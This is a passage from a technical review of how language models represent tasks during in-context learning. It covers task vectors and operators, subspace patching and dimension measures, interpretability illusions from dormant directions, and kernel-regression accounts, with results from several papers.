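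The operator does not need a separate instruction for each letter of the sequence. Xiong and colleagues tried an operator with separate averages for the first 12 positions, and its accuracy on reversal in Qwen3-8B was 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the shared averages. Because the same $w$ and $b$ apply to every letter, they can't specify which letter goes where. The operator puts the model in a state where it reverses sequences, and the model must work out the order from the query. In the notation used before, $\theta$ is fixed and $f$ does most of the computation.

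Fixed-size operators can also benefit from more demonstrations. When they all go in one long prompt, the attention left for the query shrinks towards zero and the operator becomes unreliable. Xiong and colleagues instead made an operator from each batch of eight demonstrations and averaged the operators. On the task of removing repeated letters, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 28 per cent with eight demonstrations to 46 per cent with 64.

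Xiong and colleagues then tested whether both parts of the formula are necessary, using only the template positions in Qwen3-4B. They refitted the operator twice, once so that it only shifts each head's output and once so that it only scales it. Both versions scored zero on translation, plurals, capital letters, reversal and repeated letters. They conclude that an additive shift is not enough to carry the effect of the demonstrations.

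The experiment shows that this particular design needs both the scaling and the shift, but not that an added vector cannot encode a task. A function vector is also a purely additive shift, and in the same model it scored 95 per cent on capital letters and 18 per cent on plurals, where the shift-only operator scored zero. The shift-only operator also reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 75 per cent without demonstrations to 35 per cent, so it damaged the model as well as failing to convey the task. It adds a shift in every layer, and without the scaling these additions may build up to a state the model never normally reaches.

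The results also depend on the prompt format. On translation with Qwen3-8B, a task vector scored 49 per cent when the prompts used "Input" and "Output" but 5 per cent when they used an arrow. The operator scored 67 and 63 per cent respectively. With the arrow, however, the operator scored only 8 per cent on repeated letters, compared with 35 per cent for demonstrations. A poor score for a vector may therefore be due to the prompt format rather than the task.

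### Vectors for one step at a time

In Gemma 3, Li and colleagues could identify the task with a linear classifier at almost any token, but could transfer it mainly from the colon before an answer. Different tasks often use different words, which makes them easier to identify. But the classifier also worked on nine list tasks with the same vocabulary, so tokens that are poor sources for transfer can still contain information about the task.

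Even the useful vectors often covered only the next step. When the task was to give the first, middle and last of five words, the vector restored only the first. In another task, the correct output for "upper, Greece, artists" was an antonym, a capital and a French translation ("lower, Athens, artistes"), and the vector again restored only the first part. Li and colleagues conclude that models build a usable task representation "just in time" and leave later steps until they reach them.

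Vectors did support some longer answers, including reversed or shifted lists of words, though accuracy usually declined from one word to the next. Li and colleagues scored each word separately, while Xiong and colleagues required the whole sequence to be correct, so these results conflict less with the near-zero scores for reversed letters than they appear to.

The method also partly causes the decline over a long answer. In an ordinary prompt, the model can attend to the demonstrations before every word, but after an insertion it has only one changed position and no demonstrations. Li and colleagues add that overwriting a position may erase information that earlier layers had placed there, which could explain why their vectors worked poorly for counting colours or fruits.

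The tasks on which vectors failed also differed between models. In Qwen3, vectors recovered less than half of the demonstrations' benefit on translation into French and on choosing the first of five words. Neither was among the difficult tasks in Gemma 3. Choosing the first word is a simple task, so complexity cannot be the only reason vectors fail.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They used language models to help expand a collection of written instructions into QuiteAFew, a dataset of 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each. They inserted task vectors into Llama-3-8B, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

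The 15th layer usually worked best, but even there the average correctness score was below 3. Format scores were higher, so the vectors often conveyed the kind of answer needed without producing the right one. Vectors worked for translating a sentence into French or classifying "World Cup football results" as sport. They failed at sorting "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type and at labelling parts of speech. In the first task the model only repeated the words in different orders, and in the second it repeated the sentence. Tikhonov and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from one model and depend on an automatic judge.

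To see why complex tasks fail, they made one whose steps were easy to separate. Each input was an advertisement for a car, and the output listed its colour, city and model in a fixed format called JSON:

`{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`

They compared the usual vector from the arrow with separate vectors from each stage of the last demonstration's output. For example, to get the vector for the colour, they copied the state at the punctuation just before the demonstration's colour. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 advertisements.

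| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect on any of these tokens, while the separate vectors helped with all of them. In one case, a vector from just before the word "green" in the demonstration led the model to give "red" for a red car. The vector must have encoded something like "give the colour now", and the model then found the colour in the new advertisement. The six vectors are still a fixed-size summary, and each came from a single run of the model, without averaging or fitting.

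One vector is sometimes enough for a composite task. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text, the vector for a complex visual task is close to the sum of the vectors for its parts. One position can therefore represent several parts at once. In the car task, the steps come one after another, so the model does not need to represent all of them at the start.

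### One vector for each demonstration

In some tasks, the rule becomes clear only from several demonstrations together. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is", where strings longer than five characters are labeled 1. They compared a global vector, taken from the final "is", with local vectors, one taken from the label of each demonstration. The global vector corresponds to the usual task vector. They copied the local vectors to the same positions in a prompt with different strings and random labels.

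Both global and local vectors worked on tasks such as naming capitals. On the length rule, when the strings were random mixtures of letters, LLaMA-7B was 80 per cent accurate with demonstrations, 65 per cent with the best local vectors and 56 per cent with the best global vector. Guessing between the two labels would give 50 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the information about such rules stays distributed over the demonstrations and is never combined in one vector.

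The results are mixed, as Zheng and colleagues say. With simpler strings the gap was only three points, 66 against 63 per cent. On a task that compares the two coordinates of a point, the global vector scored 80 per cent in Vicuna-7B, while the local vectors and the eight demonstrations each scored 57 per cent.

Two further experiments are weaker evidence for distributed task representations than they appear. When Zheng and colleagues erased the states at the demonstrations' labels one at a time, accuracy on the length rule fell gradually, but accuracy on capitals held up until they had erased all of them. This difference would arise even if the model combined the demonstrations in the same way for both tasks, because one pair such as "Japan is Tokyo" is enough to identify the capitals task, while every labelled string helps to locate the boundary between short and long.

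Zheng and colleagues also replaced all the local vectors in a prompt with their average, which often reduced accuracy. The damage was greatest on the knowledge tasks, where LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell to zero. But they think the local vectors converge on these tasks, in which case averaging should change them little. The averaging probably disrupts something other than the differences between pieces of evidence.

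The local vectors contain more than a copy of each demonstration. Zheng and colleagues removed the directions that encoded the length of each string. Removing them in early layers hurt accuracy, but removing them from about layer 13 onward made little difference. By then, the model had apparently turned length into something more directly useful for the rule.

### A vector that depends on the query

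Another way to improve on a fixed vector is to let it change with the query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* introduces a "linear task vector" of this kind. Let $h$ be the final-layer state for a query without demonstrations, and $h_{\text{icl}}$ the state for the same query with them. The method looks for one matrix $W$ that predicts the difference:

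$$h_{\text{icl}} - h \approx Wh$$

It fits $W$ by ridge regression on 256 unlabelled queries, each run through the model with and without 30 demonstrations. For a new query, it adds $Wh$ to the final state. The table compares this with two alternatives at the same layer, using Llama-3.1-8B on eight text-classification datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 63.5% |
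| Constant vector | 55.7% |
| Linear task vector | 75.2% |
| Two-layer network instead of the matrix | 77.7% |
| Demonstrations | 82.7% |

The paper concludes that a fixed vector cannot capture how the effect of demonstrations varies between queries. This is true at the final layer, where only the conversion into word scores remains. A constant vector added there changes each label's score by the same amount for every query, whether a film review is positive or negative. But a vector added at a middle layer can still interact with the query in later layers. On the same datasets, an ordinary task vector scored 70.8 per cent, far more than the constant vector at the final layer.

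The matrix $W$ does not depend on the query, although the added term does, so in the factorisation $W$ is the summary $A(S)$ and multiplying it by $h$ is part of $f$. This summary has a fixed size, but it is very large, with about 16.8 million entries. Its rank cannot exceed 256 because it comes from only 256 queries.

The matrix works much like a classifier trained to imitate the answers the model gives with demonstrations, and it may not resemble anything the model itself uses. An experiment with two Qwen-2.5 models fits this reading. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 per cent with its own linear task vector and 80.0 per cent with one derived from the 72-billion-parameter model. But it also took on the larger model's weaknesses. On a dataset of question types, where the larger model was less accurate with demonstrations, the transferred vector reduced the smaller model's accuracy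 from 84 to 71 per cent.

### Which failures count against a compact summary

A failed insertion is evidence against compact summaries in general only if larger fixed-size summaries also fail, or if the size needed grows with the number of demonstrations. The failures on reversal, repeated letters and the car advertisements are evidence only against using one vector at one place, because a fixed set of values at several positions did much better in each case. The constant vector's poor results at the final layer are also due to its location.

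Changing the case of letters belongs in the same group, although no one has yet shown this directly with a larger summary. The rule fits into a few words, so lack of space cannot be the problem. The capital-letter task of Xiong and colleagues goes in only one direction, so a test of this grouping would apply a task operator to the bijection tasks. If the operator also failed, direct comparison with the demonstrations would become a more likely explanation. For counting colours, the evidence supports neither conclusion, because a failed overwrite could mean that the summary was incomplete or that the insertion erased something the model needed.

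The length rule comes closest to evidence against a compact summary, because the number of local vectors grows with the number of demonstrations. But the rule needs only two numbers from the prompt, the lengths of the longest string labeled 0 and the shortest string labeled 1. The model may store more than it needs, or a few of the local vectors may already contain enough information. One could test this by copying a fixed number of local vectors while adding demonstrations and checking whether accuracy still improves.

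Successful replacements also differ in what they show about the model. Researchers built the task operator and the linear task vector by averaging or fitting over many queries, so these show that a fixed-size summary can reproduce much of the effect of demonstrations, but not that the model forms such a summary when it reads a prompt. The vectors from the car advertisements are better evidence that it does, because the model produced each one in a single run. Every task here has a short rule or a familiar form of answer, so these results don't cover arbitrary lists, on which a fixed-size summary must eventually fail.

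## Measuring how many dimensions carry the task

Suppose a model represents the task "add $k$", with $k$ from 1 to 30, as a position along one direction of a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The tasks differ in only one dimension, which has to hold less than five bits about the task, because $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$. Now suppose the model also marks in a second direction whether $k$ is even, but no later layer uses the mark. The tasks then differ in two dimensions, though only one affects the answer. The width of the stream, the number of dimensions in which the tasks differ, the number that affect the answer and the amount of information they hold about the task are four different, easily confused quantities.

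The number of tasks in a study limits how many dimensions researchers can find. They usually subtract the average over all tasks from each task's vector, which is why the three task vectors of Yan and colleagues lay in a plane. For example, this turns the vectors (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which span three dimensions, into (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), which span only two. In general, $K$ task vectors centred this way span at most $K-1$ dimensions. With 12 tasks, researchers can find at most 11 dimensions, even if the model can represent many more tasks. A low dimension count is therefore informative only if it is well below $K-1$.

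The result also depends on how one counts. If the variance is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, a rule that keeps enough directions to explain 90 per cent of the variance gives one dimension, and a 98 per cent rule gives two. Another common measure, the participation ratio, is

$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Here it gives 100/82, or about 1.2. None of these measures reveals whether the model uses a direction. A direction with little variance could still decide the answer, so the causal dimension has to come from interventions.

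### The number in an addition task

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied a family of many tasks that share the same inputs. Each prompt had five demonstrations that added the same number $k$, from 1 to 30, to inputs between 1 and 100. The model cannot infer $k$ from the query alone, whereas a country's name as a query already suggests that the answer might be a capital. Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87 per cent of these prompts correctly.

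To find where the model stores $k$, they averaged the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads over prompts with the same $k$. They then optimised a weight between 0 and 1 for each head so that the weighted sum of these averages would make the model add $k$ in a prompt without demonstrations. A penalty kept most weights at zero, and only 33 heads kept a substantial weight. With the weighted sum, the model reached 83 per cent accuracy on the 25 values of $k$ used in the search and 87 per cent on five others, compared with 89 and 92 per cent when it was given demonstrations.

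Many of these heads might only make the model answer with a number. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the outputs of some heads with their average over all values of $k$, which removes the information about $k$ but keeps the rest. When only three heads, in layers 13 and 15, kept the information about $k$, accuracy was still 79 per cent. In ordinary prompts with five demonstrations, removing this information from those three heads cut accuracy from 87 to 43 per cent, while removing it from three others among the 33 usually made almost no difference. The three heads are clearly important, but some information about $k$ must also reach the output in other ways.

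Each head has 128 dimensions, but six directions explained 97 per cent of the variation among its 30 task vectors. Thirty tasks could have spanned 29 dimensions, so the small number is not a result of testing too few tasks. When Hu and colleagues kept only these six directions in each head, accuracy fell only from 79 to 76 per cent. For these prompts, 18 numbers across the heads therefore account for most of the demonstrations' effect on accuracy.

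The six directions vary with $k$ like waves, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave of period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it encodes the units digit but not the tens digit. The four directions with periods up to 10 encode the units digit, and the two slower ones encode the approximate size of $k$.

This code uses six dimensions to represent less than five bits of information, perhaps because it keeps neighbouring values apart. If the numbers from 1 to 30 are spaced evenly along a line, neighbours are about 3 per cent of its length apart. If two waves of period 10 place the ten digits around a circle, neighbouring digits are 31 per cent of the diameter apart.

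Hu and colleagues tested these roles by keeping or removing groups of directions. When they kept only the strongest head's units directions, the model usually got the units digit right even when the full answer was wrong. When they removed those directions, the model got the units digit wrong, and these errors accounted for almost all its wrong answers. Tests of the slower directions gave similar results, though the evidence was weaker for the third head. Removing the direction for odd and even numbers had little effect. They suggest that parity is easy to guess, but the direction may simply be redundant because the units digit also determines parity.

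The heads collect $k$ mainly from the output of each demonstration. When the demonstrations in one prompt added different numbers, each output contributed its own difference, $y_i - x_i$, and the head summed these contributions with its attention weights. When all the demonstrations added the same number, errors in their contributions tended to cancel. For the strongest head, the pairwise correlations among the five contributions added up to about −1.7 on average, and the lowest possible total is −2.5. If the contributions are equally variable, their sum has less than a third of the variance it would have if they were independent. Hu and colleagues interpret this as later demonstrations correcting the errors of earlier ones.

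The results were similar in two smaller Llama models but much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's best three heads restored accuracy to only 29 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for demonstrations, and only one of them had the wave pattern. The difference may arise because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, while Llama's has a single token for every number in this range. The count of six dimensions therefore reflects how certain models encode numbers, not how many dimensions a task takes in general.

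### Compression across layers

The layer at which one measures also matters. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, followed the vector at the final arrow through every layer. For each pair of tasks, they compared the spread of the vectors within a task with the distance between the tasks' averages:

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_1 + \mathrm{var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

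A low value means that prompts for the same task give similar vectors, distinct from those for other tasks. In transformers such as Llama 3 and in the state-space model Mamba, the ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. Untrained models did not show this pattern. An inserted task vector worked best at the layer where the ratio was lowest. At about that layer, applying the model's final output step directly to the intermediate vectors began to give correct answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that early layers compress the demonstrations into a task representation and later layers combine it with the query.

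More demonstrations made the clusters tighter, and the variance within a task fell roughly as $1/K$ for $K$ demonstrations. Wrong demonstrations made the clusters looser. Accuracy fell little until more than 40 per cent of the pairs were wrong, and up to that point the ratio in the best layer stayed below one.

"Compression" in this sense can happen without reducing the number of dimensions. If every vector moves halfway towards its task's average, the ratio falls to a quarter of its original value, but the vectors still vary in as many directions as before. The result is useful mainly for choosing a layer, and it agrees with Hendel and colleagues' finding that task vectors work best in intermediate layers.

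### Longer contexts and the shape of a sequence

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the vectors change from token to token within a prompt. In one experiment, Gemma-2-27B read random walks on a six-by-six grid of words, where each step moved to a neighbouring word. Over a long walk, the model learned which words were neighbours. In the middle layers, the path of the vectors through a short new walk also became straighter, and the path's participation ratio fell.

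Prompts with demonstrations did not follow this pattern. For country-capital pairs, the path through the fixed text between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answer did not change significantly. For a set of riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context.

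They did not intervene on these shapes, so nobody knows whether the straighter paths help prediction. The grid result also concerns variation among seven tokens of one sequence, not between tasks, and seven tokens can span at most six dimensions after centring. The few-shot results show only that a model can get better at a task without its answer paths becoming straighter.

### Regression with a hidden subspace

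If all the tasks a model might face vary in only a few directions, it should need fewer demonstrations to identify one. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, state this idea as a regression problem with $d$ inputs, of which only $r$ combinations matter:

$$w = U\beta, \qquad y = w^\top x = \beta^\top z, \qquad z = U^\top x$$

All tasks share the $d \times r$ matrix $U$. The $r$ numbers in $\beta$ specify the task, and $z$ contains the $r$ coordinates of the input that affect the output.

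Suppose a task has three inputs but only the first matters, so that $y = \beta x_1$. A learner that uses only the first input can find $\beta = 2$ from the single demonstration $x$ = (1, 1, 0) with $y$ = 2. If the learner fits all three inputs, this demonstration doesn't determine which of the first two produced the 2. Ridge regression with a very small penalty then gives the weights (1, 1, 0). It predicts 1 instead of 2 for the query (1, 0, 0), and 1 instead of 0 for (0, 1, 0). Tang and colleagues call this off-subspace leakage.

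Their theorem splits the prediction of ridge regression on all $d$ inputs into two parts:

$$\hat y = z^\top \hat\beta + \Delta$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the estimate that ridge regression would make from the $r$ relevant coordinates alone, and $\Delta$ is the leakage. With $M$ noiseless demonstrations, the error in $\hat\beta$ is at most of order $\sqrt r/M$, apart from a logarithmic term, as long as $M$ is at least some multiple of $r$. This error comes only from the penalty, which shrinks the estimate towards zero. The shrinkage is proportional to the length of $\beta$, which is about $\sqrt r$, and to the size of the penalty, which the theorem sets to a constant divided by $M$. The width $d$ does not appear because $\hat\beta$ does not use the irrelevant inputs. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds a term of order $\sigma\sqrt{r/M}$.

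The leakage does depend on the width. In a finite set of demonstrations, irrelevant inputs correlate with relevant ones by chance, so the regression attributes part of the relevant inputs' effect to them. The bound on $\Delta$ grows with the total variance of the irrelevant inputs, which is $d - r$ if each has a variance of one. It shrinks with more demonstrations, but part of it remains if the relevant and irrelevant inputs are truly correlated.

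Leakage can account for most of the error. Suppose there are 4,096 independent inputs, 73 relevant directions and 100 noiseless demonstrations. Ridge regression with a tiny penalty then recovers on average 100/4,096 of the squared length of $w$, so about 98 per cent of the initial squared error remains. A learner that already knew $U$ would need only 73 demonstrations to get every answer right. A predictor therefore benefits from a small $r$ if it learned the relevant directions beforehand, as a language model might in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where new tasks lie in a subspace at an angle to the training subspace.

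### Patching the concept subspace

Tang and colleagues then looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, and prompts with 12 demonstrations. For each prompt, they made a corrupted version that kept the format, length and query but broke the relation, for example by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations. They ran the model on both versions and, at layer 30 of 32, copied part of the final token's vector from the clean run into the corrupted run.

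To choose the part to copy, they measured how the final token's vector varied together with the model's output vector for the first token of the correct answer. They kept the directions that accounted for 98 per cent of this shared variation, which were 68 to 73 of 4,096 in Llama and 45 of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, where they used layer 27. The table gives the accuracy after each patch.

| Part copied from the clean run | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
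|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Concept subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| All other directions | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Whole vector | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| Clean prompt, for comparison | 66.0% | 57.0% |

In Llama, the subspace restored 20.5 of the 26 lost points, or 78.8 per cent. In Qwen it restored 83.7 per cent. The other directions restored nothing in either model. (Tang and colleagues call the 40 per cent baseline "corrupted" in one place and "zero-shot" in another, so it may come from prompts without demonstrations.)

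In a swap test, they chose an entity that has an answer under each of two relations and copied the subspace from a prompt for one relation into a prompt for the other. Llama gave the answer for the inserted relation 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent without a patch. A random subspace of the same dimension gave 2.3 per cent, and a subspace fitted to unrelated relations gave 3.3 per cent.

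The random control is weak because a random set of 73 directions contains on average only 1.8 per cent of the squared difference between two vectors, so the patch changes very little. The subspace from unrelated relations is a better control because its directions matter for some task. Tang and colleagues also added noise of equal size inside and outside the task subspace. When the noise was about twice as long as the original vector, noise inside the subspace reduced accuracy to just over 20 per cent, while noise outside it left accuracy at about two thirds.

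These experiments show that a small part of the vector controls the answer, but they are much weaker evidence that this part represents the task. Both runs had the same query, and by layer 30 the model has nearly finished computing its answer. If the query is "France", the clean run's vector may already encode "Paris", and copying it would restore the right answer without transferring the relation. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dummy query. In the swap test, copying the whole vector made Llama give the inserted relation's answer 76 and 64 per cent of the time in the two directions. Its ordinary accuracy on those relations was 75 and 64 per cent, as expected if the patch copied finished answers.

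The size of the subspace also suggests that it encodes more than the relations. Thirty-four relations can differ in at most 33 centred dimensions, but the subspace had about twice as many. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with English words that the model had to translate into either French or Spanish. These two rules differ in one centred dimension, but the same method found 92. The extra directions probably encode words, since the method selects directions that vary with the answers. This would also explain why the remaining directions restored so little.

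The directions outside the subspace were sometimes useful. In another test, Tang and colleagues took the change that demonstrations made to Llama's vector and added parts of it to a run without demonstrations. When they added only the part outside the subspace, accuracy rose from 39 to 58 per cent as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 12.

Inside the subspace, vectors also clustered by relation and hardly at all by prompt format. This seems to conflict with Opiełka and colleagues' finding that function vectors change with the format. But directions that encode answers would produce the same clusters, because a prompt's correct answer is the same in every format. To isolate the task, one could fit the subspace to each relation's average vector at a middle layer and patch between prompts with different queries.

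### Steering through directions the model does not use

A subspace patch can also succeed through a hidden pathway like those that Liu and Chen planted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network that copies its input through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output ignores the first unit. The second unit is dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third unit. If the source input is 7 and the current input is 3, the hidden vector changes from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The patch works by using the first unit's difference between the two runs to switch on the dormant unit, which makes it seem, wrongly, to have found where the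 network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something away, and it had to name Mary as the recipient. They used an optimiser to find a direction in one MLP layer that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching that direction removed 47 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the entire layer did not reduce the preference. The matrix that multiplies this layer's activations discards at least 2,304 of their 3,072 dimensions. Removing the discarded part of the direction should have made no difference if the rest carried the signal, but it reduced the effect to 13.5 per cent.

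Several controls can help detect this illusion. One is to patch the whole component, since it is suspicious if patching a small part of it has a larger effect. Another is to remove the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, then check whether the remainder varies between ordinary prompts. A third is to remove the subspace in an ordinary prompt, which tests whether the model needs it there. Random subspaces can't rule out the illusion, because a random direction is unlikely to combine an ignored direction and a dormant one in the way that produces it.

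Patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem of dormant directions, according to Makelov and colleagues. Tang and colleagues patch the residual stream, and their patches have less effect than copying the whole vector, so copied answers are a more serious concern there than dormant directions. Hu and colleagues used an optimiser to choose heads, but the vectors they inserted were averages of natural activity, and removing $k$ from the three main heads also reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts.

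### Few dimensions without a task summary

A subspace can pass these tests without containing a summary of the task. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) studied Ministral 3, a three-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Each prompt showed nine labelled images from three classes and a tenth image to classify. The labels were invented words, so the model could not answer from the classes' real names.

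They trained a projection of the token just before each label to give images of the same class similar vectors. One fixed projection worked for ten collections of images, including aircraft, flowers and textures. In the best layer, a simple classifier using the projected vectors was about 90 per cent accurate, compared with 82.4 per cent for the model itself. The participation ratio of the projected space was about 10, in a model with 3,072 dimensions. Removing the space's 15 strongest directions lowered the model's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for removing 128 random directions.

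These dimensions describe the images, not the rule that assigns labels. Randomly relabelling the examples hardly affected how the space formed. The model appears to use this space to compare the new image with the labelled ones, which is a non-parametric method. With 10 numbers per image, nine examples take 90 numbers and 100 would take 1,000. A low-dimensional space can therefore reduce the computation needed to compare images without removing the need to compare them.

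Removing the space improved accuracy on most tasks where the model had to judge whether two parts of the query matched. In those tasks, similarity to the earlier examples is misleading. The figure of 10 may partly reflect prompt length, since 10 dimensions are always enough to preserve all the similarities among 10 images.

### When dimension would limit learning

A task representation may be small because the tasks require few dimensions. To show that its dimension limits learning, an experimenter would have to make the tasks more demanding and find that the representation doesn't grow. The experimenter could replace the addition tasks with rules of the form $ax + b$, and then with rules that have three or more independent numbers, giving plenty of demonstrations for each. If the number of causally important directions rises with the number of unknowns, the model is using as many as the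 tasks require. If it stops rising and errors on the larger tasks persist however many demonstrations the model reads, a limit becomes plausible. The model might instead lack a function that can apply the larger rule, so the experimenter should also make more dimensions available to the representation, change nothing else, and see whether the errors fall.

The experiment would have to vary the number of unknowns separately from the model's width, which the test of the $\min(k, d)$ bound did not do. It would also have to measure how much information the directions carry as well as how many there are, because by the counting argument for arbitrary lists, a few very precise dimensions could hold more than many imprecise ones. The number of dimensions can also depend on the training tasks, since the small networks of Yan and colleagues used directions outside the main task subspace when their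 training included enough different tasks.

No measurement in language models has yet shown such a limit, and one of Hu and colleagues' results suggests a different weakness. With five demonstrations, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B added the right number 64 per cent of the time. Without demonstrations, it was right 95 per cent of the time when the researchers inserted a single head's average output for the right $k$, multiplied by five, along with outputs from other heads that contained no information about $k$. The head's code for $k$ was therefore good enough for almost every answer, and the model lost accuracy either because it failed to work out $k$ from one prompt or because it didn't write $k$ strongly enough for later layers to use.

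Learning can also continue while the dimension stays roughly the same. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the subspace had between 68 and 74 dimensions as the number of demonstrations rose from 2 to 12, with no steady trend. Llama's accuracy rose from 55 per cent with one demonstration to 75 per cent with 12.

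## Language models compared with standard statistical predictors

Suppose 1,000 demonstrations follow the rule $y = 2x$, except for the five whose inputs are closest to 7, which all have the output 20. Those five points barely change a line fitted to all the demonstrations, so the line still predicts about 14 for the query 7, while an average over the five nearest demonstrations predicts 20. Researchers can look for such differences in a language model's outputs, which lets them compare it with standard predictors without replacing any activations. They can also compare how predictions improve as prompts get longer, because a non-parametric predictor can keep improving after a parametric one has levelled off.

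### In-context learning as kernel regression

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models predict with the formula

$$\hat y = \frac{K(x_1, x)\,y_1 + \dots + K(x_n, x)\,y_n}{K(x_1, x) + \dots + K(x_n, x)}$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how similar the query $x$ is to the input $x_i$. If two positive film reviews have similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the query and a negative one has 0.1, the formula gives a 90 per cent probability of "positive". Softmax attention computes the same kind of average when its value vectors contain the labels.

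Their theoretical argument starts from an ideal predictor. It assumes that training text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from token to token and determines which tokens are likely. Each task corresponds to a different starting state. The argument then has three steps:

1. As demonstrations accumulate, the ideal predictor becomes almost certain of the task. Its answer approaches the label probabilities for the query under that task.
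2. A matrix $T_x$ records how reading the input $x$ changes the probabilities of the hidden states. The kernel is a dot product between the entries of two such matrices, after a rescaling based on their covariance in the training text.
3. With this kernel, the weighted average of the demonstrated labels approaches nearly the same probabilities. Its random error shrinks about as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ demonstrations.

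A gap remains that more demonstrations do not close, and it grows with the difference between the task's text and the training text.

The theorem shows that two calculations give similar answers. The first is task retrieval, and neither calculation has to keep the demonstrations. The second uses a kernel that is a dot product between lists of fixed length, so the query factors out of both sums, as in linear attention. A fixed-size summary could therefore replace any number of demonstrations. With 100 hidden states, each list has 10,000 entries. The summary might be enormous for real language, but this theory does not require a non-parametric mechanism.

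Han and colleagues also looked for kernel regression inside GPT-J, using film reviews. Some attention heads concentrated on the labels of the demonstrations. For each of the model's 448 heads, they averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighting each label by the head's largest attention weight within that demonstration. The best head's average matched the model's prediction for 89.2 per cent of reviews and the true label for 86.4 per cent.

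If the model's errors were unrelated to the head's, the two would still agree on about 79 per cent of reviews, given the model's reported accuracy of 89.6 per cent on this dataset. The actual match is clearly better, although it comes from the best of 448 heads. On four other two-label tasks, the best head matched 73 to 84 per cent of the model's predictions. On a three-label test of whether one sentence implies another, the best head's average was reported to be 97.4 per cent accurate and GPT-J itself only 38.3 per cent, which is hard to believe.

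The heads that best reconstructed the predictions tended to attend to demonstrations that GPT-J, given each text alone, would continue in a similar way to the query. Earlier layers may therefore have already computed the query's sentiment, and the head would then find the matching label. The head would still be comparing the query with the demonstrations, but the comparison would depend on a function learned in training.

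Han and colleagues name two facts that their account doesn't explain. The order of the demonstrations affects real models but doesn't change the formula's answer. The formula also gives uninformative answers when the labels are random, whereas Pan and colleagues found that real models' accuracy was well above chance in that case.

### Kernel regression built into a model for tables

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, built the formula into a model. They started from TabICL, a transformer trained on synthetic tables that predicts the label of a new row from labelled rows in its context. Their version, KernelICL, replaces TabICL's small final network with a weighted average of the labels. They tried three kernels on 55 real datasets with two possible labels each. As a control, they fine-tuned a version with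 an ordinary final network in the same way.

| Final step | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original TabICL, averaged over 32 versions of each table | 83.33% |
| Original TabICL, single run | 83.05% |
| Fine-tuned control with a small network | 82.91% |
| Dot-product kernel | 82.88% |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.79% |

The kernel's accuracy is at most 0.12 percentage points lower than the control's, and it lets a user see how much each labelled row contributed to a prediction. Many rows can contribute, however. The Gaussian kernel spread its weight about as widely as if it had weighted 29 per cent of the table's rows equally and ignored the rest. When the nearest-neighbour version always used only five rows, its accuracy was 81.28 per cent.

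The averaging works well because of the representation it uses. With similarly concentrated weights, predicting from nearest neighbours was about five points more accurate in KernelICL's learned space than in the raw columns. On a diabetes dataset, neighbours in the learned space were especially similar in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors.

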